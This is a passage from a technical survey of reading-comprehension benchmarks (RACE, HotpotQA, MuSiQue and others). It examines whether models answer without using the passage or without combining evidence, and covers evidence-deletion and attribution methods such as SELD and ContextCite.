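If a model has trouble finding the evidence, removing the rest of the passage should help. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) tested this on 500 RACE questions with five pre-BERT models. Annotators kept only the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks how much a writer paid for a first meal at an Italian restaurant. The annotators cut its passage from 272 words to 56, which include the prices of a sandwich and a salad.

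The models scored between 39.0% and 41.6% on the full passages and between 39.7% and 43.1% on the shortened ones. The largest gain was 3.9 points, and one model did slightly worse. In contrast, Min and colleagues' models improved on SQuAD when given only the oracle sentence.

RoBERTa scored 40.0% from the options alone, and the older models did about equally well with the passage. The older models may therefore have been choosing mostly by the options and hardly using the text, in which case a shorter passage would make no difference. In another test consistent with this explanation, Parikh and colleagues replaced the whole passage with the correct option, word for word, so that simple matching would give a perfect score. One model reached 66.0%, and the other four scored between 49.5% and 53.9%.

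The models could learn to match text when matching led to the right answer. After training on passages that stated the answer outright, they scored between 95% and 99% on similar passages, but only between 27% and 29% on normal ones. They had apparently learned little matching from RACE's own training questions. The unchanged scores on shortened passages are another case of the weak-reader problem, and are little evidence of how much text RACE questions require.

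Parikh and colleagues also replaced the three wrong options with options from other questions. People given these questions without the passage got 86.4% right, because they could choose the option that fitted the question. The difficulty of guessing therefore depends heavily on having wrong answers written for that question.

### RACE in 2026

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 380 RACE questions with and without the passage. The models had to answer directly, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. The table shows six of the models.

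| Model | With passage | Without passage | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 67.4% | 59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 56.1% | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 54.2% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 53.4% | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 50.0% | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 47.1% | 36 |

RoBERTa's R was 38 after training on tens of thousands of RACE questions with the passages removed. Most of these models do at least as well without the researchers training them this way, and Gemini 3.8 Flash does much better.

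The scores with the passage are also surprisingly high. Berzak and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 648 RACE questions. For 18.3% of the questions, all three agreed that there wasn't exactly one correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA. The researchers estimated from this that nobody should score much above 88.8% on RACE. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3%, on a different selection of questions. Perhaps the judges were too strict. The model could also have learned which of two defensible answers an exam writer tends to prefer, or may have seen the answer key.

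### Cues, knowledge and memorised items

A language model that picks the right option without the passage may be using cues in the options, general knowledge, or memory of the question. For example, when asked what a charity does, a model might choose "sick children" because general knowledge makes it the obvious answer or because it has seen the question before.

Testing a model on the answer options alone gives some idea of how much they reveal. RoBERTa scored 40.0% this way. But most recent tests don't train a model to look for cues in the options, so they can easily miss them. It is harder to tell whether a model is using general knowledge or remembering the question, because RACE has been public since 2017 and the 2026 scores don't show which of its questions the models had seen.

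Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well on RACE as gpt-oss-120b, although it scored 31.6% to the larger model's 65.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This suggests that academic knowledge isn't what makes RACE questions guessable. The explanation could be everyday knowledge, sensitivity to cues or exposure to RACE in training.

Eltahir and colleagues tried to make elimination harder by pooling the options of four questions about the same passage, so that each question had 16 possible answers. Without the passage, average accuracy fell only from about 52% to about 48%, although guessing would get 6%. This small drop doesn't rule out cues in the options, because models can often match options to their questions. Models may also infer something about the missing passage from the other three questions.

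Results also depend heavily on whether the model may abstain. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) gave four OLMo models questions from several datasets without the passages and let them reply "unanswerable".

| Dataset | Correct without the passage | Expected from a simple strategy |
|---|---|---|
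| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% to 6% | Near 0% by guessing |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52% to 56% | About 50% by always abstaining |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 36% to 61% | About 50% by guessing |

"Unanswerable" is the correct reply to about half the questions in SQuAD 2.0, so the high scores there don't mean that the models knew half the answers. On BoolQ, abstaining earns no credit, which is how one model could score 36%, well below chance. The models could also abstain on SQuAD 1.1, so their scores there probably understate what they knew. But many SQuAD questions, such as the one about who went to hear Luther speak, are hard to answer in the expected words without the paragraph.

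### Failing without the passage, then succeeding with it

A model that gets a question wrong without the passage and right with it has presumably used the passage, but its training may still have helped. Wu and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had not answered correctly without the passage, using earlier or later versions of the passages from Wikipedia's edit history. The models' accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the Wikipedia text in their training data, from 71.1% to 12.5% for one OLMo 2 model on BoolQ. People's accuracy didn't consistently fall.

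The score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance because Wu and colleagues had removed every question that the model's first answer got right. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would therefore score zero. The 12.5% suggests that the model mostly repeated its first answer when the passage was unfamiliar. The comparison between similar and dissimilar passages isn't entirely clean, because they belong to different questions and the least similar group may be small.

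### The wrong article

Another control is to supply an unrelated passage. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about research articles on tropical diseases. Its dataset has three parts: A covers facts stated in the article, B requires inference from several findings, and C covers the article's conclusions, with the discussion section removed. Models could select any number of options, including none, and got credit only for exactly the right selection.

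On A and C, four models scored almost zero with a randomly chosen article, which was worse than with no article. This was mainly because they left between 82% and 100% of their answers empty, which was appropriate when the article didn't support any option. The result is good evidence that the models' answers depend on the article, but it doesn't show what they could have answered if forced to choose.

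The results on B were more mixed:

| Model | Right article | Wrong article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% | 26.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.2% | 45.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 13.0% | 17.6% |

Picking one option at random would score 21%. GPT-5-mini's three scores are so close that the article seems to have made almost no difference. One question is what best distinguishes dogs that survive rabies from those that don't. The correct option is antibodies in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, "indicating immune effector entry into CNS". Someone who knows immunology could choose it without the article, but it is also the longest option and the only one with an explanation.

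Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't separate these possibilities. When they tested models on the options alone, none beat chance. But some scores were near zero, far below chance, so the models must often have given no answer. A model trained on the options, as RoBERTa was on RACE, might have found cues that didn't show up in these models' answers.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores with the right article. Wei and colleagues wrote new questions on 96 articles published in March 2026, after all but one of the models had been released. GPT-5-mini scored 89.8% on the new version of A and 90.5% on the original, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Da Silva and Eicher (2026) caution in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* that a late publication date makes it less likely that a model has trained on a text but doesn't rule it out. Wei and colleagues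 report scores on the new questions only with the article supplied, so the comparison doesn't explain how GPT-5-mini scored 47.7% on B without one. The fresh items in the previous section tested memorisation more directly, but only for sentence pairs.

### Writing or choosing questions that need the text

Test designers can keep models from answering many questions without the passage by using information that the models don't have. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote contexts containing new or very obscure knowledge. GPT-5.1, the best model on the full test, solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when the contexts were removed.

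Filtering an existing dataset takes less work. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, drops any question that at least two of three models answer correctly without the file. The models may decline to answer, so lucky guesses are less common. The final set has 1,414 of the original 1,604 questions.

Eltahir and colleagues applied a similar rule to multiple-choice questions, where luck matters more. If three models guess at random among four options, at least two will be right 15.6% of the time, so the filter discards some perfectly good questions. On RACE it flagged 64.4%, which would have left too few questions per passage, and they kept the dataset unfiltered. (That share is higher than the three models' scores on the 380 questions would suggest, so it probably comes from a larger set.)

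Filtering removed 49.7% of QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. Qwen3-8B, which was not used in the filtering, still got 33% of the remaining questions right without the article. Filtering removes only the questions that the models used for it can guess, so a different model may still be able to guess some of the rest.

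## HotpotQA: questions meant to need two paragraphs

Most questions in the earlier datasets depend on one part of the text. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) designed *HotpotQA* to contain questions that depend on two. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, where a hop is a step from one piece of text to another. Within a year, three other groups had tested whether HotpotQA's questions needed both parts.

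### Two linked paragraphs and eight distractors

Yang and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles. They asked for a question that required both paragraphs, along with the sentences that supported the answer. This produced 112,779 questions.

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, written from two articles joined by a hyperlink. One example is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The paragraph on that basketball tournament lists Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the paragraph on Hield lists his team as the Sacramento Kings. Hield is the bridge because the question is about him but doesn't name him.

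About a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" Each paragraph lists the three members of one band, so the answer is yes. Yang and colleagues knew that some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" So they also collected some yes-or-no questions, such as whether two bands come from the same country.

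In the standard version, a model gets ten paragraphs. Two are the ones the crowdworker saw, called the gold paragraphs, and the other eight are distractors that share words with the question. A program chose the distractors after the crowdworker wrote the question, so the crowdworker couldn't check whether any of them offered a tempting wrong answer, as Reeve the baker does in the lighthouse passage.

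Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the development and test sets. They excluded 18,089 questions by crowdworkers who mostly wrote single-paragraph questions, and 56,814 that a baseline model answered correctly and confidently. They then read 100 of the remaining questions and judged that 92% were multi-hop and 6% needed just one of the gold paragraphs.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

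Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that can't combine paragraphs. It processes the question with each paragraph separately and produces, for each, an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score.

This model scored 67.1 F1, when the best published system had 69.8 on the hidden test set. With each question cut to five words, starting from the question word, it still scored 52.1. (BERT's very low score in Sugawara and colleagues' one-sentence test was therefore probably due in large part to picking the wrong sentence.)

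People can also answer many of these questions with only one of the two gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the gold paragraph that contained the answer and the eight distractors. The students scored 82.1 F1, while another group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

To find out why, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Category | Share | Example |
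|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught? The passage mentions several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government post did the star of a certain film hold? Only one actress in the passage held one. |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known for shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? It had only one founder, so the shipbuilding is unnecessary. |
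| Single step | 8% | When did a certain album come out? |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% | |

The 27% doesn't fit the students' scores very well. If they had scored zero on those questions and as well as the other group on the rest, their F1 would have been

0.73 × 87.4 = 63.8

The students scored 82.1, so they must have got most of those questions right anyway. Some questions probably left only two or three plausible answers, and the students may have already known others. A question can therefore strictly need both paragraphs and still be quite easy to guess from one.

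Comparison questions were much harder for the single-paragraph model. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% were clearly multi-hop, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" Another 36% might be multi-hop, depending on the text. The model scored 54 to 56 F1 on these two groups, which is near chance because most comparisons have two possible answers. It scored 70.5 F1 on the 17% that needed only one paragraph.

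Bridge questions make up 79% of the development set, so a rough estimate from these figures is that 31% of all its questions need both paragraphs (0.79 × 27% + 0.21 × 45%), or 38% if the uncertain comparisons are included. Both estimates are far below the 92% that Yang and colleagues reported. The two groups agree fairly well on how many questions were single-step from the start (6% and 8%). They differ mainly because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account and looked for parts of the question that a reader could ignore.

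### Sentences scored separately, and WikiHop's answer choices

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, set a stricter limit. Their models score each sentence against the question without using any other sentence, then pick the one most likely to contain the answer. The table shows how often the chosen sentence contained the answer.

| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | Model based on BiDAF |
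|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence with the answer describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which matches the question closely enough for a model to answer without identifying the family's company.

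Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of the questions in both multi-hop datasets don't require multi-hop reasoning. For HotpotQA, this conclusion is slightly too strong, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. A sentence may contain several candidate answers that a model can only tell apart by using another sentence.

WikiHop's roughly 40,000 questions come from a database of facts rather than from crowdworkers. Each question gives a person or thing and a relation, such as Navarro and "employer", and the model picks the answer from a list, which has about ten choices according to *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (2019). A program assembled each passage by following connections between Wikipedia articles and the things they mention, so that the evidence could be spread over several documents.

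A model that saw only the question and the choices got 59.7% right, while three published systems that also had the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Chance is about 10%, so the model without documents achieved roughly 90% of the best system's above-chance performance. Much of that performance is explained by the choices. In Navarro's case, only one choice, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organisation that could be an employer.

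Chen and Durrett then turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the passage to each correct answer. A model without the passage got 68.0%. The reader model BiDAF++, trained on the same multiple-choice questions with the passage, got only 70.0%. But when they trained BiDAF++ to extract answers from the text and used the choices only at test time, it got 76.0%. Since the questions and architecture were the same, the difference suggests that training with the choices led the first version to make little use of the passage. On WikiHop, training on extraction gave no such advantage.

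### Paragraphs that break the shortcut

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found that 26 of 50 bridge questions had a shortcut that lets a model answer by finding the only plausible candidate. One question asks what an international football body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended first step is to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel. But only one paragraph mentions a vote by that body in 1992, so a model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without that step. If a model relies on this shortcut, adding a second plausible candidate should make it answer less accurately.

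Their program adds a misleading paragraph in three steps:

1. It copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with something similar, such as "World's Best Defender".
3. It replaces the article's title, and any mention of the other gold paragraph's title, with unrelated titles. The copy is then about someone or something else, and the original answer is still the only correct one.

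The researchers checked 50 altered examples and found none that contradicted the original answer. The table shows exact-match scores for four models, with four misleading paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. The two-hop model chooses which part of the question to work on at each of two steps.

| Model | Normal training, normal test | Normal training, altered test | Altered training, altered test |
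|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-hop, also trained to find evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop, also trained to find evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

When the one-hop model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its new answer overlapped a misleading paragraph 96.3% of the time. Jiang and Bansal take the drop in score as a sign that the model exploits shortcuts instead of doing multi-hop reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that the model often does this, but it still kept 63% of its score. On some of the questions it newly got wrong, the model may have used the first paragraph but given it too little weight against several near-copies of the second.

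Training the one-hop model to mark the supporting sentences raised its score on the altered test by seven points, with the rest of its architecture unchanged. Training that rewards only the answer does less to teach a model the first step.

Min and colleagues also looked for better distractors among real paragraphs. From the 50 that best matched each question, they chose the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. With these distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on distractors chosen the same way raised its F1 to 60.1, although the model still couldn't combine paragraphs.

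This recovery is a reason for caution about the last column of Jiang and Bansal's table. Their altered paragraphs are odd. In one, "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" is an Indian information technology company. A model could learn to avoid such paragraphs without connecting information from two paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal balanced how often the new titles appear, which removes one cue of this kind, but the mismatch between title and text remains.

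### Disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph model shows that a system can do well without combining paragraphs, but not how ordinary models, which get all ten at once, arrive at their answers. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They call reasoning disconnected if a model handles parts of the evidence independently and then simply combines the results.

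Their example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One gold paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other says that India became independent in 1947. The test has four steps:

1. Remove the Cold War paragraph, run the model on the rest, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the one about India, and run the model again.
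3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.
4. Compare it with the reference answer. If it is right, the model has succeeded although neither input contained both gold paragraphs.

If the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8 in the first run and "Korea" with 0.2 in the second, the combined answer is India. The first run was enough because the passage mentions only one country gaining independence. If another paragraph said that Ghana became independent in 1957, the model would need the date of the Cold War to choose between India and Ghana, and the test would be much harder to pass.

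The same method applies to identifying evidence, except that step 3 pools the paragraphs selected in the two runs. For a question with *k* pieces of evidence, there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups (one way for two pieces, three for three and seven for four), and a model passes if at least one division works.

For each question, the score for disconnected reasoning is the lower of the model's F1 on this test and its F1 on the full passage. The language model XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and Trivedi and colleagues attribute 54.4 of those points (76%) to disconnected reasoning. That leaves 17.5 points from connecting facts. A much simpler recurrent network got about as many points from connecting facts but scored only 60.2 overall, so nearly all of XLNet's gain over it came from questions that don't require a connection.

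As a check, they ran the test on a version of XLNet that handles one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test as on the full passages. They also fine-tuned the models on a little of the altered data, since a missing paragraph might itself hurt performance, and the results hardly changed.

The 54.4 points are still better evidence of what XLNet can do with one paragraph than of how it answers when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently when given only part of the passage. For example, it may connect two paragraphs when it has both but choose the only plausible country when it has one. They also note that the test wrongly penalizes a model that has already learned a missing fact, such as when the Cold War began, and connects it properly with the text. This was probably a small problem for XLNet but would be a serious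 one for current language models.

They also proposed a harder version of the dataset, which adds copies of each question with one gold paragraph missing. A model gets credit only if it answers the question and identifies which copies lack the necessary evidence. An XLNet model trained specifically for disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions but only 40.7 on this version.

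### Is a one-step answer the model's fault?

When a question can be solved in one step, the fault is arguably in the dataset, not the model. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name as "pygmy chimpanzee". A sensible reader short of time would answer from that paragraph, and the graduate students apparently did much the same.

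This seems right as a judgement on a single answer, since it would be odd to mark a model down for not using a paragraph it didn't need. Min and colleagues make the related point that whether a question needs multi-hop reasoning depends on the evidence as well as the question. The bonobo question, for example, would need two steps if the passage described five animals.

But the reply doesn't justify the usual reading of HotpotQA scores, that a high score shows an ability to combine facts. It also doesn't address how the model would perform on a different passage. "Pygmy chimpanzee" was a good guess only because there was one animal to choose from, and the one-hop model in Jiang and Bansal's experiment often kept guessing even when a second candidate made guessing unreliable. Models are also trained on these questions, and if the shortcut works on most of them, training does little to teach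 a model anything else.

Making the passage longer doesn't by itself make the questions require two paragraphs. When Min and colleagues gave the single-paragraph model 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, it scored 39.1 F1. Adding the gold paragraphs raised the score to 53.1, so much of the loss had come from the search failing to find them. Even among 500 distractors, the model could often find the answer without combining information from different paragraphs.

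### MuSiQue: building the question from its steps

To build *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined single-step questions, so that they could test each link before using it. For instance, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets a question with *k* steps right with probability *p*ᵏ. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones, it is right with probability *r* regardless of the number of steps. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, working through the steps is better for two-step questions (0.81), but guessing is better for four-step questions (0.66). The links matter because adding steps makes guessing more attractive unless *r* is small.

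The construction had five main stages:

1. The researchers collected single-step questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD, and paired those where the answer to one appears in the other.
2. They dropped a first question if trained models could answer it without any passage.
3. They hid the linking name in the second question ("Who succeeded ____?") and gave models the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, they usually dropped the question. Only 26.5% of second questions survived.
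4. They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps, and kept any question, answer or paragraph in the training set from also appearing in the test set.
5. They added distractors to make 20 paragraphs per question, taking them from the gold paragraphs of other questions, and crowdworkers wrote the final wording.

The result was 24,814 questions. The comparison below gives answer F1 scores for models that Trivedi and colleagues trained on about 20,000 examples from each dataset.

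| Reader | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Passage only | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |

People scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, while the single-paragraph model scored 32.8 points lower. The best model not limited to a single paragraph scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues describe this gap as three times larger than the gap on earlier datasets.

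Removing the shortcut filter raised the single-paragraph model's score considerably, to 59.2. Using an ordinary random split instead of separating the training and test sets raised it even more, to 85.1. The method was partly responsible for this second increase, because the same single-step question could appear in as many as 100 longer ones, and a random split would have let models memorise many of the answers.

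MuSiQue also reduced disconnected reasoning less than it appears from the table. The type of model in that row scored 47.3 with ordinary training, so 37.8 is 80% of its normal score. The share was also 80% (63.4 out of 79.5) on 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset of composed questions. MuSiQue made questions harder for every model, but disconnected reasoning could still account for most of what the models answered correctly. The test is somewhat easier to pass on longer questions, because there are more ways to divide the evidence.

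A second version of the dataset addresses this more directly by giving every question a second, nearly identical passage that lacks the answer to one step. A model must answer the question and also recognise which passage is sufficient. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, and the best model scored 34.8.

### Do language models combine or recall?

The best scores on MuSiQue are now far higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.3 on clean input in the distractor tests described in the section on SQuAD. But language models can now answer from memory, which the models of 2021 mostly could not do. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received only the questions and scored 39.7 F1 on HotpotQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue, about twice and nearly five times the question-only scores in the table above. Stronger models answer more questions this way, according to the same study. MuSiQue's filter removed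 what the models of 2021 could recall, which was much less than current models can. Recall can also make up for missing text. Lei and Liu found that 18% to 22% of correct MuSiQue answers stayed the same when the context no longer supported them (see the next section).

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested small open models on MuSiQue and, to reduce the role of memory, on NeoQA, whose questions are about fictional events. They gave the models 18 documents, two of which contained the needed evidence. They then examined whether wrong answers came from failing to find that evidence or failing to combine it. Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 5 to 11 points when those documents were at the end. The researchers conclude that the main problem is finding the evidence. As they acknowledge, the hint also spares the model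 from dealing with the other 16 documents, so the gain is an upper estimate of the benefit of finding the evidence.

When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, it did about as well with all 18 documents as with only the gold documents, so reasoning seems to help a good deal with distractors. This doesn't show that the model combined the two gold documents, because it was given both in each condition.

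Laying out the right steps doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models could identify which steps of a MuSiQue question depend on which. Qwen3-32B scored 0.985 F1, while the 8B version scored 0.809, partly because it copied the example in its prompt. But the 32B model's answers were worse, at 0.419 F1 compared with 0.504 for the 8B model. With written reasoning, the 32B model's answers improved to 0.579.

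*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) examines the written reasoning of six reasoning models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. People annotated 1,080 responses, recording which documents each response used and whether each step was right. Correct answers came almost entirely from responses with exactly the required steps, all of them correct. DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception, since on MuSiQue it often reached the right answer with steps that didn't match the required ones.

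That mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the model took a shortcut. The most common departure across all the models was using more documents than necessary, and a response that uses both gold paragraphs and a third counts as imperfect even though it may have combined the evidence properly. The well-matched responses are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model that already knows the answer can still write out the expected steps. A better test would be to edit the passage so that someone other than Buddy Hield is the tournament's most valuable player, and see whether the model's answer changes.

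## Deleting evidence from a language model's context

Deleting one sentence from each film plot made the MovieQA models fail on most questions. Language models are harder to test this way, because they may answer correctly from their training or by guessing. Lei and Liu measured how often a language model's answer stayed the same when they deleted evidence, and compared this with the effect of deleting other text.

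### Matched deletions

Lei and Liu took questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which both have marked evidence sentences. For each question, they made two shortened contexts, one by deleting an evidence sentence and the other by deleting an unmarked sentence of exactly the same length in tokens from the same paragraph. The second is the control deletion.

One question asks whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The evidence deletion removes Lang's birthplace, and the control removes a sentence about Lang leading an expedition. The language model Olmo-3-7B correctly answered "No" with the full context and after either deletion.

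The answer usually stayed the same after both deletions. This happened in 63% to 78% of pairs in the data that Lei and Liu used to develop their method. In their main test, which used new questions and four open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, it happened in 3,057 of 4,459 pairs (69%).

A marked sentence may be redundant, so these figures don't show how often models managed without necessary evidence. The unanswerable contexts in MuSiQue's second version offer a stricter test. Lei and Liu took the questions that a model answered correctly with the complete context and checked whether it gave the same answer with the unanswerable context. The smallest model did so for 18.3% of these questions (46 of 252), and the largest for 22.4% (103 of 460). Some of these answers may still have had support in the context, because MuSiQue's builders agreed with the official label for only 45 of the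 50 examples they checked by hand.

About four in five correct answers therefore changed when the evidence was removed, which seems to conflict with the 63% to 78% of answers that stayed the same. Part of the difference is that deleting one sentence removes less than MuSiQue does. But the 63% to 78% also includes wrong answers. On MuSiQue, Lei and Liu examined cases where a model gave the same answer with the complete context, the unanswerable one and a control of equal length that kept the key paragraphs. Only 15% to 29% of those answers were correct.

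### Scoring the words a model doesn't say

Before it writes the first word of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Lei and Liu's detector, SELD, compares these scores before and after a deletion. If *a*ᵢ is the score of token *i* with the original context and *b*ᵢ its score with the shortened one, then

SELD = 1 − Σᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²)

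where *ā* and *b̄* are the averages. The fraction is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, so SELD is 0 when the pattern stays the same and rises as the pattern changes.

Suppose the question is what the lighthouse's first keeper had trained as, and the vocabulary has only five words. The scores are invented:

| Next word | Whole passage | Evidence deleted | Control deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
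| clockmaker | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| baker | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| sailor | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| keeper | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| lamp | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Probability of "clockmaker" | 99.7% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| SELD | – | 0.23 | 0 |

The model answers "clockmaker" every time. The control deletion halves all the scores, which lowers the answer's probability but leaves the correlation with the original scores at exactly 1. Deleting the evidence doesn't change the answer's probability, but it reorders the unlikely words, and the correlation falls to 92/120 = 0.77. Someone who checked only the answer's probability would therefore wrongly conclude that the control deletion had removed the evidence.

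Something similar happened with Lang and Goss, which Lei and Liu chose as an illustration. SELD was 0.0034 after the evidence deletion and 0.0009 after the control, but the probability of "No" fell more after the control.

Across all pairs with unchanged answers, SELD was higher for the evidence deletion 82.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 70.3% for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions and the strongest baseline that Lei and Liu had planned to test. This measure gives most weight to the most likely words, whose probabilities change little when the answer stays the same. For the drop in the original answer's probability, the figure was only 53.9%. SELD did just as well when Lei and Liu left out the 1,000 most likely tokens.

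The 82.7% success rate is for choosing between two deletions from the same context. SELD would be much less reliable as a general way to detect lost evidence. When Lei and Liu used it to rank compressed contexts of similar length by how much evidence they had lost, it was right about half the time, as were the other two scores they tried.

Relevance probably explains part of SELD's success, because a sentence about the subject of the question tends to affect the scores even if the model doesn't need it. Lei and Liu gave only the question and the two deleted sentences to a reranker, a model that rates how relevant a text is to a query. It picked out the evidence 75.7% of the time, more often than Jensen–Shannon divergence did. SELD's accuracy was seven points higher than the reranker's, which suggests that SELD measures more than relevance but doesn't show that the answer depended on the deleted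 sentence.

### Attributing an answer to sentences

One can find out which sentences an answer depends on by deleting sentences from the context and measuring how the answer's probability changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to attribute a model's statements to parts of its context. It distinguishes the sentences that cause a model to write a statement from those that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

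Their method has three steps:

1. Delete a random selection of the context's sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write the same response.
2. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit the equation log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's attribution score.

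The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, so few deletions are needed. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Deleting several sentences at once also helps detect redundant evidence. Suppose a model gives "whale oil" a probability of 0.9 if either of the two whale-oil sentences is present, and 0.3 if both are missing. On the equation's scale, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.3 becomes −0.85. Over many random deletions, the average is 2.20 when sentence 4 is present and (2.20 − 0.85)/2 = 0.675 when it isn't, so its weight is about 1.5. Sentence 5 gets the same weight. These weights correctly identify both sentences as relevant, although the equation wrongly predicts that deleting just one of them would lower the probability.

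Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, which answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered HotpotQA questions, and summarized CNN and Daily Mail stories. Deleting the sentences the method ranked highest lowered the probability of the response at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. Ranking sentences by average attention weight worked nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, which is another reason not to rely on attention weights.

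They also report that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even in a long context. That may be an underestimate, because they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of the response by a factor of two or more, and redundant sentences fail that test.

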